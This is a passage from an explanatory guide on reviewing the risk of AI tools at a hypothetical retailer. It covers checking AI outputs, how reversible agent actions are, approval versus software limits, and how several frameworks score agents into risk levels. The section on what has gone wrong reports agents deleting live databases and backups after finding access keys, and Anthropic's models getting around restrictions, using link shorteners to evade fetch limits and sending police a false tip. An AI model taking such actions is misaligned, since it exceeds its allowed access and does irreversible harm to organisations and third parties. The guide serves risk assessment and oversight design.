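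Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. When Fox and colleagues moved one of their AI checkers from planted omissions to real medical notes, it flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission, up from 25%. It also flagged 22% of the notes in which the auditors had found nothing, up from 3%. The retailer should therefore also have a second person check a random sample of replies employees have already sent. If that person checks 300 replies and finds no errors, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its replies are wrong.

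Measuring only what finance staff do with the claims Tool B flags would miss the false claims it doesn't flag. Suppose it checks 300 claims a night and six are false. If it flags 80% of the false claims and finance staff stop 80% of those, the retailer pays about 2.2 false claims a day. Even if staff stopped every false claim that Tool B flagged, the retailer would still pay 1.2 a day, because nobody examines unflagged claims individually.

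The 80% rates come from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food assistance payments. When the researchers assumed that reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone. With ordinary reviews as well, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 did. The retailer's finance team could similarly examine 15 randomly chosen unflagged claims each morning. At the rates above, it would find only about one false claim a month, so checking them wouldn't save much money. But if Tool B started missing most false claims, the team would find several a month and know that something was wrong.

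## What changes when a tool can act, and how to judge whether an action can be undone

If Tool A drafts a wrong promise, an employee has a chance to catch it before the customer reads it. Tool C issues refunds of up to $200 without that check. If it issues a refund that the customer isn't entitled to, the money leaves at once, and the first person to find out is the customer, who has no reason to complain.

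### What acting adds

The most basic difference between a tool that drafts or checks and one that acts is that the second leaves no pause between its output and the effect. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare AI agents with the credit models that banks use. When a credit model produces a wrong estimate, some time and usually a review come before any loss. An agent's output is the action itself, so Nagaraj and Lee want reviewers to ask how far an action reaches and how hard it is to undo, as well as how accurate the model is.

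The pause gives somebody a chance to stop a bad reply before an employee sends it, but it doesn't make Tool A's mistakes easier to undo. Once the reply is sent, the retailer can't take it back.

Systems that act also work fast. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy might get ten refunds wrong before a colleague notices, while Tool C could get hundreds wrong overnight. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an alleged case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a developer who took a minute to stop it would have lost about 28,000 files. IMDA warns that unauthorised actions are hard to stop in real time through oversight, and that making people approve actions continuously leads to alert fatigue.

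Errors can also build on each other. IMDA's example is a supply-chain system that invents an inventory figure, after which later steps order far too much stock or too little. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the risk over a whole task. If each step has a probability h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in T steps is:

**1 − (1 − h)^T**

With h at 0.1%, a 20-step task has a 2.0% chance of a harmful action and a 40-step task has a 3.9% chance. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but under the formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance. The formula also doesn't measure how much damage results. In a chain like the stock order, one early error can spoil every later step, which can do much more damage than an isolated error.

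A system that acts also needs credentials, and it may be able to use some that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, 2026). Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a post on a programmers' site, identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. If that account is right, a reviewer who checked only the agent's own settings would have missed the danger. The permission inventory also has to cover any passwords and keys in the material a tool can read.

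### How much freedom people give agents

The most detailed data on how people use AI systems that act come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests from a model to a software tool) made through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude then classified each call from the surrounding text.

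By those classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

A rate of 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions a day. The sample also includes calls that only read something. If half the calls were read-only (Anthropic doesn't give a figure), the irreversible share of the calls that could change anything would be 1.6%.

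Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, while putting bug fixes into live web applications scored 3.6. Reading sensitive data can be riskier than changing something, though Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. By default, users approve each action, but they can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, while users with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

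Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they stopped the agent in time.

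People appear to supervise harder tasks less. In the API sample, a person was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

The study has several limits:

- It covers one provider, which sells the agents it studied, and the data end in early 2026.
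- Almost half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work and often reverse it.
- Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When they checked Claude's classifications against internal data, it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the human-involvement figures are upper bounds.
- Anthropic could examine API calls only one at a time, and couldn't tell real actions from tests. Ten calls that are each easy to reverse might together do something that isn't.

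The irreversible share has another weakness. Claude could see that an agent was deleting a file, but usually had no information about whether the customer had a working backup. The study describes reasonably well how people supervise agents, but an organisation still has to find out which of its own tools' actions it can undo.

### What has gone wrong

Several organisations have found out whether a deletion could be undone only after an agent had made it. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database instead of a test one, and that the backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the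 finished edit of a television season weeks before release, and the backup failed there too. Because backups existed, both deletions were probably reversible in theory.

The best-documented unintended actions on outside systems involve Anthropic's Claude models. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some models also used link shorteners to evade the limits of their web-fetching tool.

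In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip about seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions".

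A list of prohibited actions will always have gaps like that one. If the software had instead allowed only actions on a permitted list, it would have blocked the tip unless someone had deliberately added form submissions to that list.

Anthropic judged the effects of all these cases to be minimal, but that was largely because the recipients didn't act on what they received. The police treated the tip as spam and didn't pass it on to investigators. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic couldn't withdraw the tip until it knew the tip had been sent, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations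 until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such actions.

These incidents are useful mainly as a guide to what a reviewer should ask before accepting that an action is reversible. They don't show how often agents fail, because journalists report the dramatic cases and nobody counts the days when nothing goes wrong.

### Four questions about undoing an action

A reviewer can start with the type of action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. It grades drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, internal case notes as reversible, closing a case as semi-reversible, messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible.

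Judged by these classes alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The agent's risk is higher if it can access sensitive data.

But the type of action alone doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A note in a customer's file is easy to correct until a colleague refuses the customer a refund because of it. The reviewer needs to ask four questions that are more specific.

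**Can the organisation restore the earlier state?** A record can be restored if the system keeps the old value or if there is a backup that the tool's account can't delete. The reviewer should have someone restore a test record, since a backup that nobody has tried may not work.

**How soon will someone notice the error?** A customer who receives too little money will probably complain within days, but one who receives too much may never mention it. If nobody complains about an error, the organisation will find it only if it checks its own records.

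**Has anyone relied on the result?** IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. But even a meeting becomes expensive to move once somebody has booked a flight to attend it. IMDA also warns about changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

**What does the repair cost?** The cost includes staff time, compensation, and any correct work that disappears when the organisation restores an old backup.

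Nagaraj and Lee combine the first two questions in a formula. They treat recoverability, written ψ, as part of severity:

**severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)**

**ψ = chance of detecting the error in time × chance of repairing it once detected**

If the retailer has a 90% chance of detecting a certain error in time and an 80% chance of then repairing it, ψ is 0.72, and 28% of the potential harm remains. If it has excellent backups and can repair 99% of the errors it detects, but detects only 30% in time, ψ is about 0.30, and 70% of the harm remains. It would then gain far more from detecting errors sooner than from improving its backups.

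The probabilities are hard to estimate before a tool goes into use, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative. The formula is still useful because it shows that being able to undo an action helps little if nobody knows when an action needs undoing.

### 160 wrong records and one email

Suppose Tool C makes 400 edits to customer records a day and 2% of them are wrong, which makes eight wrong records a day. Each takes an employee 15 minutes to repair. The total depends on when someone notices:

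| Found after | Edits made | Wrong records | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | 8 | 2 hours |
| 5 days | 2,000 | 40 | 10 hours |
| 20 days | 8,000 | 160 | 40 hours |
| 60 days | 24,000 | 480 | 120 hours |

After 20 days, the repair takes a full 40-hour working week, although every edit is reversible, and that is only if the retailer knows which 160 records are wrong. If it knows only that some of the 8,000 edits are wrong, and checking each takes a minute, it needs another 133 hours to find them. Restoring a backup from 20 days ago would be quicker, but it would also erase 7,840 correct edits. By then, some of the errors will have had consequences, such as parcels sent to old addresses.

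Regular checks can shorten the delay with little work. If an employee spends 20 minutes a day examining 20 random edits and recognises every error, there is a 33% chance each day of finding at least one error. On average, the retailer would discover the problem after three days, when there would be 24 wrong records that would take six hours to repair.

Suppose that Tool C could also send email, and that it sent one customer's new address to another person. Even if somebody noticed a minute later, the retailer could apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it couldn't make the recipient forget the address. In the formula, the chance of repair is zero, so ψ is zero however quickly someone detects the error. For most customers, the harm would be slight. But if the customer had moved to escape a violent partner and the email went to him, the harm could be far worse than that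 from 160 wrong records.

Daily checks are a good safeguard for the records, but they can't undo an email that has already gone out. Nagaraj and Lee prove within their model that an organisation can meet a strict limit on irreversible harm only through prevention, no matter how much detection or repair it does. However, the proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. An employee who reads every email before it goes out can stop some of the bad ones, so the result doesn't rule out human approval as a safeguard.

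An organisation can also make some actions reversible for a while. If the mail server held Tool C's messages for ten minutes before sending them, the retailer could cancel them. This would restore the pause that Tool A has, provided that a person or another program checked the messages in that time.

### Human approval or limits in software

IMDA recommends requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. Hsu and colleagues, however, argue that a well-designed system that acts without approval "may be safer" than one that depends on an unreliable person to step in.

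Two arrangements differ in what happens when a system can't continue or goes wrong. In one, the agent handles a task and calls on a person when it meets something uncertain. Research on automation has found that people who supervise a competent system become slow and disengaged, so the person may be least prepared when the agent hands over. In the other, software blocks any action outside fixed limits, and the system falls back to a safe state that the organisation has tested. A bank's card-fraud system, for example, approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve the decision, but only within rules the bank has set.

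Hsu and colleagues are equally sceptical of systems that nominally require approval. They classify such a system as one that acts without approval of each step if the logs show that people accept nearly everything by reflex.

The retailer could compare two versions of Tool C. One proposes refunds of up to $3,000 for an employee to approve. The other pays up to $200 without approval, and the payment system rejects anything larger. Suppose a customer makes a fraudulent request for $3,000, and the employee, like the physicians who checked AI drafts, catches only a third of bad requests. With the first version, the retailer loses $2,000 on average. With the second, it can't lose more than $200 on a single refund.

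But the second version can make many refunds. If a fraudster submits 300 requests for $200 overnight and Tool C pays them all, the retailer loses $60,000. The retailer therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment. With a daily limit of $4,000, it could lose no more than that before staff arrived in the morning.

Neither limit helps with a wrong refund of $150, because the payment system can check the amount but cannot judge whether the customer deserves the money, as an attentive employee could. Hsu and colleagues give no accident figures for the two arrangements, and their claim covers only systems with a tested safe state. It does not support removing human approval because it is slow and putting nothing in its place.

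Anthropic also opposes rules that require approval of every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather have people able to monitor agents and intervene. That works for code, which developers can test before release, but much less well for a payment, because the money has gone by the time someone intervenes.

Human approval can still be useful if people have fewer actions to approve. If eight of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, an employee who approves only those eight can spend several minutes on each. Approving all 1,000 in a working day would leave less than 30 seconds for each.

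### Tool C's actions one by one

Tool C's permission to update customer records is too broad for the four questions, so the reviewer splits it into the changes Tool C makes:

| Action | Can the retailer restore the earlier state? | When will someone notice? | Who relies on it? | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 | No, it can only ask for the money back | Perhaps never | The customer, once the money arrives | Up to $200 |
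| Change of delivery address | Yes, if the system keeps the old one | When a parcel goes missing | The warehouse, at the next dispatch | Minutes before dispatch, a new parcel after it |
| Change of account email | Yes, if the system keeps the old one | When the real customer can't log in | Anyone who uses it to reset the password | Minutes, or the cost of a stolen account |
| Note about a complaint | Yes | When a colleague reads it | The next employee to handle the customer | Usually minutes |

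A wrong refund cannot be undone, but each one costs the retailer at most $200. The retailer can accept some of these losses, as it already does when its own staff issue wrong refunds, as long as it limits the daily total.

Changing the account email is the more dangerous action, although it looks like an ordinary edit and the retailer could reverse it in seconds. Someone who gets Tool C to change the email address on another customer's account can then reset the password and place orders with a saved card, and the real customer may not find out for weeks.

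Fraud also makes the four answers worse at once. A fraudster makes the harmful action more likely, picks accounts where the damage is large, and tries to delay discovery. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk. In their simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times what they got by averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%. The inputs were invented, but a reviewer who considered only Tool C's accidental mistakes would underestimate its risk for the same reason.

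The simplest change is to remove Tool C's permission to edit account emails and have it pass those requests to an employee. If employees can't handle them all, the retailer could delay each change by 24 hours and notify the old email address, so that the real customer can object. Tool C can still change addresses if the order system keeps the old ones and Tool C's account can't delete them. The reviewer should check this on a test account by having Tool C change an address and then asking an employee to restore it.

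## Turning the answers into a risk level

The retailer's reviewer has to convert the findings about each tool into a risk level, which determines whether the tool gets a 4-hour, 40-hour or 80-hour review. Organisations can do this by adding up points, taking the worst score, multiplying a few ratings, or asking a short list of deciding questions.

The choice of method matters because the same tool can be in the lowest level under one method and the highest under another. Some frameworks use "Tier 1" for the lowest risk and others use it for the highest, so the names "lowest", "middle" and "highest" are clearer.

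### Typical inputs

IMDA lists nine factors that affect the risk of an agent. Some affect impact (how bad a failure would be) and others likelihood (how probable it is). Access to external systems affects both, because an agent connected to outside services can leak data to them and take in malicious text from them.

| Factor | Affects | Riskier example | Safer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Executes financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
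| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads customers' personal data | Reads public information |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes to a database | Only reads it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Emails outsiders | Schedules meetings |
| Access to external systems | Both | Browses the open web | Uses a trusted internal knowledge base |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses every step | Follows a set procedure |
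| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Extracts action points from a transcript |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Vendor reveals little about how it works | Built and run in-house |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents hand work to each other | One agent works through a sequence |

IMDA doesn't assign points to these factors or give a formula for combining them. The list also has no separate factor for how well people check the output, which matters more for Tools A and B than most of the listed factors do. The *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)*, listed in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, addresses a related gap by covering tasks that depend on AI-generated information that may be incomplete or inaccurate.

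### Adding up points

Canada's federal government uses a weighted sum, in which some questions carry more points than others. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15, and the type of decision for 8. A system that scores up to 25% of the 169 points is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

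A system with a raw score of 48 scores 28.4% (48 ÷ 169), which is Level II. The department also answers 41 questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality and privacy, for up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. The system's score then falls to 40.8 points (48 × 0.85), or 24.1%, which is Level I.

The deduction is all or nothing. A department with 62 safeguard points has 80.5% of the maximum and gets the full deduction, while one with 61 has 79.2% and gets none. In this example, that one point determines the level. Most systems won't be so close to a boundary, since the deduction moves a system from Level II to Level I only if its raw score is between about 44 and 49. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in handling claims show a raw score of 30 and a safeguard score of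 29. The system got no deduction, so its final score was also 30, but it was in Level I anyway.

In a long questionnaire, a weighted sum can also let low scores offset high scores on the most important questions. A system that scored the full 52 points for impact and nothing elsewhere would get 30.8%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". That combination is unlikely, because a system that could seriously harm people's rights, health and finances would probably get points for its data and design too.

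Unknown answers cause another problem, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risks, a department that doesn't know whether its system can be exploited gets a lower risk score than one that knows it can. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* has a safer rule, which is to choose the higher rating when there is uncertainty or disagreement.

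The same answers can produce different risk levels depending on how they are weighted. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes rating an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how widely harm could spread) and how quickly its policy changes. Each institution chooses its own weights, and a weighted average of at least 2.5 triggers mandatory controls. With equal weights, an agent rated 3 (the worst) for autonomy and reversibility and 1 (the best) for the other two scores 2.0, which is below the threshold. If the institution puts 40% of the weight on each of the first two ratings and 10% on each of the others, the same agent scores 2.6 and the controls become mandatory.

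### Taking the worst score

The Digital Transformation Agency uses the highest rating in any risk category as the overall rating, so low ratings in other categories can't offset a high one. A tool that is low-risk in seven categories and high-risk for privacy is high-risk overall.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply a similar rule to twelve dimensions:

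| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Agent acts, a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | A specific task | A domain or function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Full authority to execute transactions |
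| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
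| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

A tool is in the lowest level only if it scores 1 on all twelve. It is in the highest level if it scores 3 on any of them, or if it is so autonomous that the user only observes. All other tools are in the middle. The framework also has a threshold of 1.5 for the average score, supposedly to help separate the lowest level from the middle, but it never changes the result, because a tool that scores 1 on everything averages 1, and any higher score already rules out the lowest level.

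The framework's example of a decision support system only advises, and its average score is 1.42. Under the rule, it still gets the highest risk level because it scores 3 for data sensitivity, since some systems of this kind use regulated medical or financial data. Liu and colleagues argue that low-risk properties should never offset a high-risk one.

The paper's example transaction agent averages 1.25, which puts it in the middle risk level. It scores 1 for action authority, meaning "read-only or advisory", but according to the paper, agents of this type execute purchases and payments. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3 in the paper's rubric. Correcting this score raises the total from 15 to 17 and the average to 1.42, the same as the decision support system's, and puts the agent in the highest level. The example also scores 1 for reversibility, although a payment is rarely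 fully reversible. A busy reviewer can make similar mistakes, since specialists misapplied their own rubric in a published example.

Almost no assistive-only tool inside a company can qualify for ARC's lowest risk level, because it would have to work without internal documents, confidential emails or customer records, and without memory even within a session. A tool that rewrites public web pages might qualify, but none of the paper's seven example agents do. One of them, an autocomplete tool that only suggests code, is at the middle level because it keeps some context during a session and may read confidential code. Yet the paper says elsewhere that such tools should be at the lowest level.

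This could overwhelm reviewers. If the organisation with 100 requests a year used ARC's levels and 65 of its 70 light requests moved to the middle level, reviewers would need 4,220 hours, more than the 4,000 needed to give every tool the same 40-hour review. Making the middle level's review much shorter would avoid this, but riskier tools in that level would also get the shorter review.

When a tool's worst score sets its risk level, each added dimension makes the highest level more likely. If a tool has a 10% chance of scoring 3 on any one dimension, independently of the others, it has a 34% chance of landing in the highest level with four dimensions and a 72% chance with twelve. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these figures, but an organisation that uses the worst score should still keep its list of dimensions short.

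### Multiplying ratings

Multiplication makes sense when the numbers measure real quantities. A 2% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $200, and halving either number halves the expected loss. But most risk ratings only rank risks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a method that multiplies four ratings: how critical the system is, how autonomous it is, what permissions it has and how far harm could spread. A simple content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 48. According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, each rating runs from 1 to 4, and a product of up to 6 is low risk, 7 to 24 is medium, and 25 or more is high.

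Under this method, a tool that only assists and has little autonomy can't be rated high-risk. If it has the lowest ratings for autonomy and permissions, then even with the highest ratings for the other two factors it scores 4 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 16, which is medium. A system rated 2 on all four factors also scores 16. The first could be a tool that advises doctors on drug doses and the second an agent that tidies shared folders, and a reviewer who saw only the scores couldn't tell them apart.

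Hospitals have used a similar calculation for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail, rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why the product can mislead. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. But raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second, even though the first change isn't known to be worse. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in particle radiotherapy, makes the same objection and adds that averaging ratings across raters isn't justified either.

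Weighted sums have a similar weakness, because adding ratings treats every one-point step as equal. The worst-score rule needs no arithmetic, but it treats a 3 for memory as just as serious as a 3 for irreversibility.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine a product with a sum:

**R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T**

- **I** is impact, from 1 to 10. A tool that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a person with authority to make important decisions scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10.
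- **A** is autonomy, from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 4, the agent escalates exceptions and nobody reviews routine actions. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.
- **T** adds up the agent's software tools, to a maximum of 20. A read-only tool counts 0.5 if it uses internal data and 1 if it uses an outside service. A tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes counts 5.

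The highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores below 15.2 is in the lowest risk level, and one that scores 28.5 or more is in the highest. An agent that executes trades, with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, scores 35.2 and is in the highest level.

The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless software tools from dominating the score. One of the example agents indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, which add up to 30 points. The cap and the weights reduce its score from 32 to 9.2, which puts it in the lowest level.

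The formula's weakness is that human approval lowers the score too much. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.0, so the agent is always in the lowest level, even if it can make irreversible wire transfers. Approval also counts twice, because an impact score of 10 already requires that nobody confirms the action. This might be reasonable if the approver caught nearly every error, but the score is the same whether the approver investigates each transfer or clicks "yes" every four seconds.

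### Asking deciding questions

Reviewers can assign a risk level from a short list of questions, without any arithmetic. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other agencies in April 2026, takes a similar approach. It bases a model's materiality on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank might measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. As for purpose, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks are generally riskier.

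A model needs more rigorous oversight if either its exposure or its purpose makes it material. If the bank judges a model immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material. A model that forecasts demand in the staff canteen would probably be immaterial. Under the guidance, the bank still keeps such models on record, much as it would with a common intake form.

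SR 26-2 wouldn't cover the retailer's three tools even if a bank owned them, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide how to govern such systems. It also isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The retailer can copy its structure but can't claim that regulators have endorsed that structure for AI agents.

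To set up an AI agent for its IT requests, Dayos, a company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk requests (60% of the total) without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for the medium-risk ones (30%), and doesn't handle the highest-risk ones (10%).

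Scoring each type of request separately is sensible, because an agent can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. But Dayos puts password resets in the lowest level, reasoning that it can correct mistakes without lasting damage. If an impostor gets an employee's password reset, Dayos can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read the employee's email. Tool C can change account emails, which carries the same danger.

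A lookup table is another way to avoid arithmetic. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* describes a hospital team that supplemented the multiplied score with a table from the car industry's guidelines. The table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of severity, probability and detectability. Someone has to decide those priorities in advance, so this works only with a few inputs. Three questions with three answers each produce 27 combinations, while ARC's twelve dimensions produce 531,441.

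The EU AI Act's test also uses questions, based on its list of high-risk uses and its exemptions. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that legislators set the risk levels by assessing risk in the abstract, but companies still have to assess the risks of their own systems.

People can find even a short list of questions difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) turned the Act's test into an online questionnaire and tried it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched the first 11 people use it, and five of the ten who later gave feedback felt confident applying the test this way. The other 67 used a revised version on their own, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions.

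The wording of the questions caused some of the mistakes. In the questions about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. The study mainly measured how people experienced the questions, so it doesn't show how many of the 67 people chose the correct level.

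For the retailer, two questions might be enough:

1. **Could the tool contribute to serious harm that the retailer couldn't repair, such as an injury, a stolen account or a leak of sensitive records?** If so, it goes in the highest level.
2. **Can the tool act, or does its output settle cases that nobody examines individually?** If so, it goes in the middle level. Otherwise, it goes in the lowest.

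Tool A is in the lowest level if it only drafts replies about late parcels and refunds, because an employee handles each reply. If it also drafts answers about whether a product is safe to use, it belongs in the highest level. The retailer could keep it in the lowest level by having staff answer safety complaints without a draft from the tool.

Tool B is in the middle level because finance staff approve unflagged claims in batches. Tool C is in the highest level as long as it can change the email address on a customer's account. Without that permission, it drops to the middle level if the retailer limits its total daily refunds and can restore old delivery addresses.

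Answering these questions still takes judgement, especially about what counts as "serious". Their main advantage is that a later reviewer can see which answer put a tool in its risk level and challenge that answer. If the tool had a score of 19.8 instead, the reviewer would have to work backwards through the ratings to find what produced it.

### Scoring the retailer's tools

The retailer can compare the methods by applying them to the same three tools. Under the formula from *Recursive Governance*, Tool A's two read-only connections give it a T of 1, and Tool B's three give it a T of 1.5. Tool C can issue refunds (5 points), make three kinds of reversible edit (7.5), and read from two systems (1), so its T is 13.5.

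| | Impact (I) | Autonomy (A) | Software tools (T) | Score (R) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | Lowest |
| Tool B | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 12.6 | Lowest |
| Tool C | 6 | 4 | 13.5 | 19.8 | Middle |

The ratings for impact and autonomy are judgements. Tool B gets 4 for autonomy because it passes exceptions to staff, but nobody reviews the rest individually. If a reviewer gave it 5 because it runs all night without supervision, its score would rise to 15.6, which is in the middle level. Tool C stays in the middle level with any impact rating from 5 to 9. Removing its most dangerous permission, which lets it change account emails, lowers its score by only one point, to 18.8. If an employee had to approve every action, its score would fall to 9.0, which is in the lowest level.

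ARC gives very different results. Tool A scores 2 for system reach, blast radius and data sensitivity, and 1 for everything else. Its average is 1.25, and it is in the middle level. A reviewer could argue that order histories are regulated data, because privacy law protects them in many countries. Data sensitivity would then score 3, and Tool A would be in the highest level.

Tool B scores 3 for autonomy because it runs without real-time oversight. It also scores 3 for persistence and aggregation risk because it keeps 90 days of flags and compares new claims with them. Any one of these scores puts it in the highest level, and its average is 1.75. Tool C is also in the highest level. It scores 3 for action authority, blast radius and reversibility, and its average is 1.83. The two averages are almost the same, although Tool B can't change anything and Tool C pays out money.

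The Cloud Security Alliance's method multiplies ratings for criticality, autonomy, permissions and spread of harm, in that order. With rough ratings, Tool A scores 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4, Tool B scores 2 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 16, and Tool C scores 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36.

| Method | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Governance* formula | Lowest | Lowest | Middle |
| Cloud Security Alliance product | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
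| ARC's worst score | Middle | Highest | Highest |
| Two deciding questions | Lowest | Middle | Highest, or middle without account emails |

None of the four methods puts Tool A above Tool B or Tool B above Tool C. The methods differ mainly in where one level ends and the next begins. Their agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four used the same judgements about the tools. Still, a reviewer can probably trust the order of the tools more than their exact levels.

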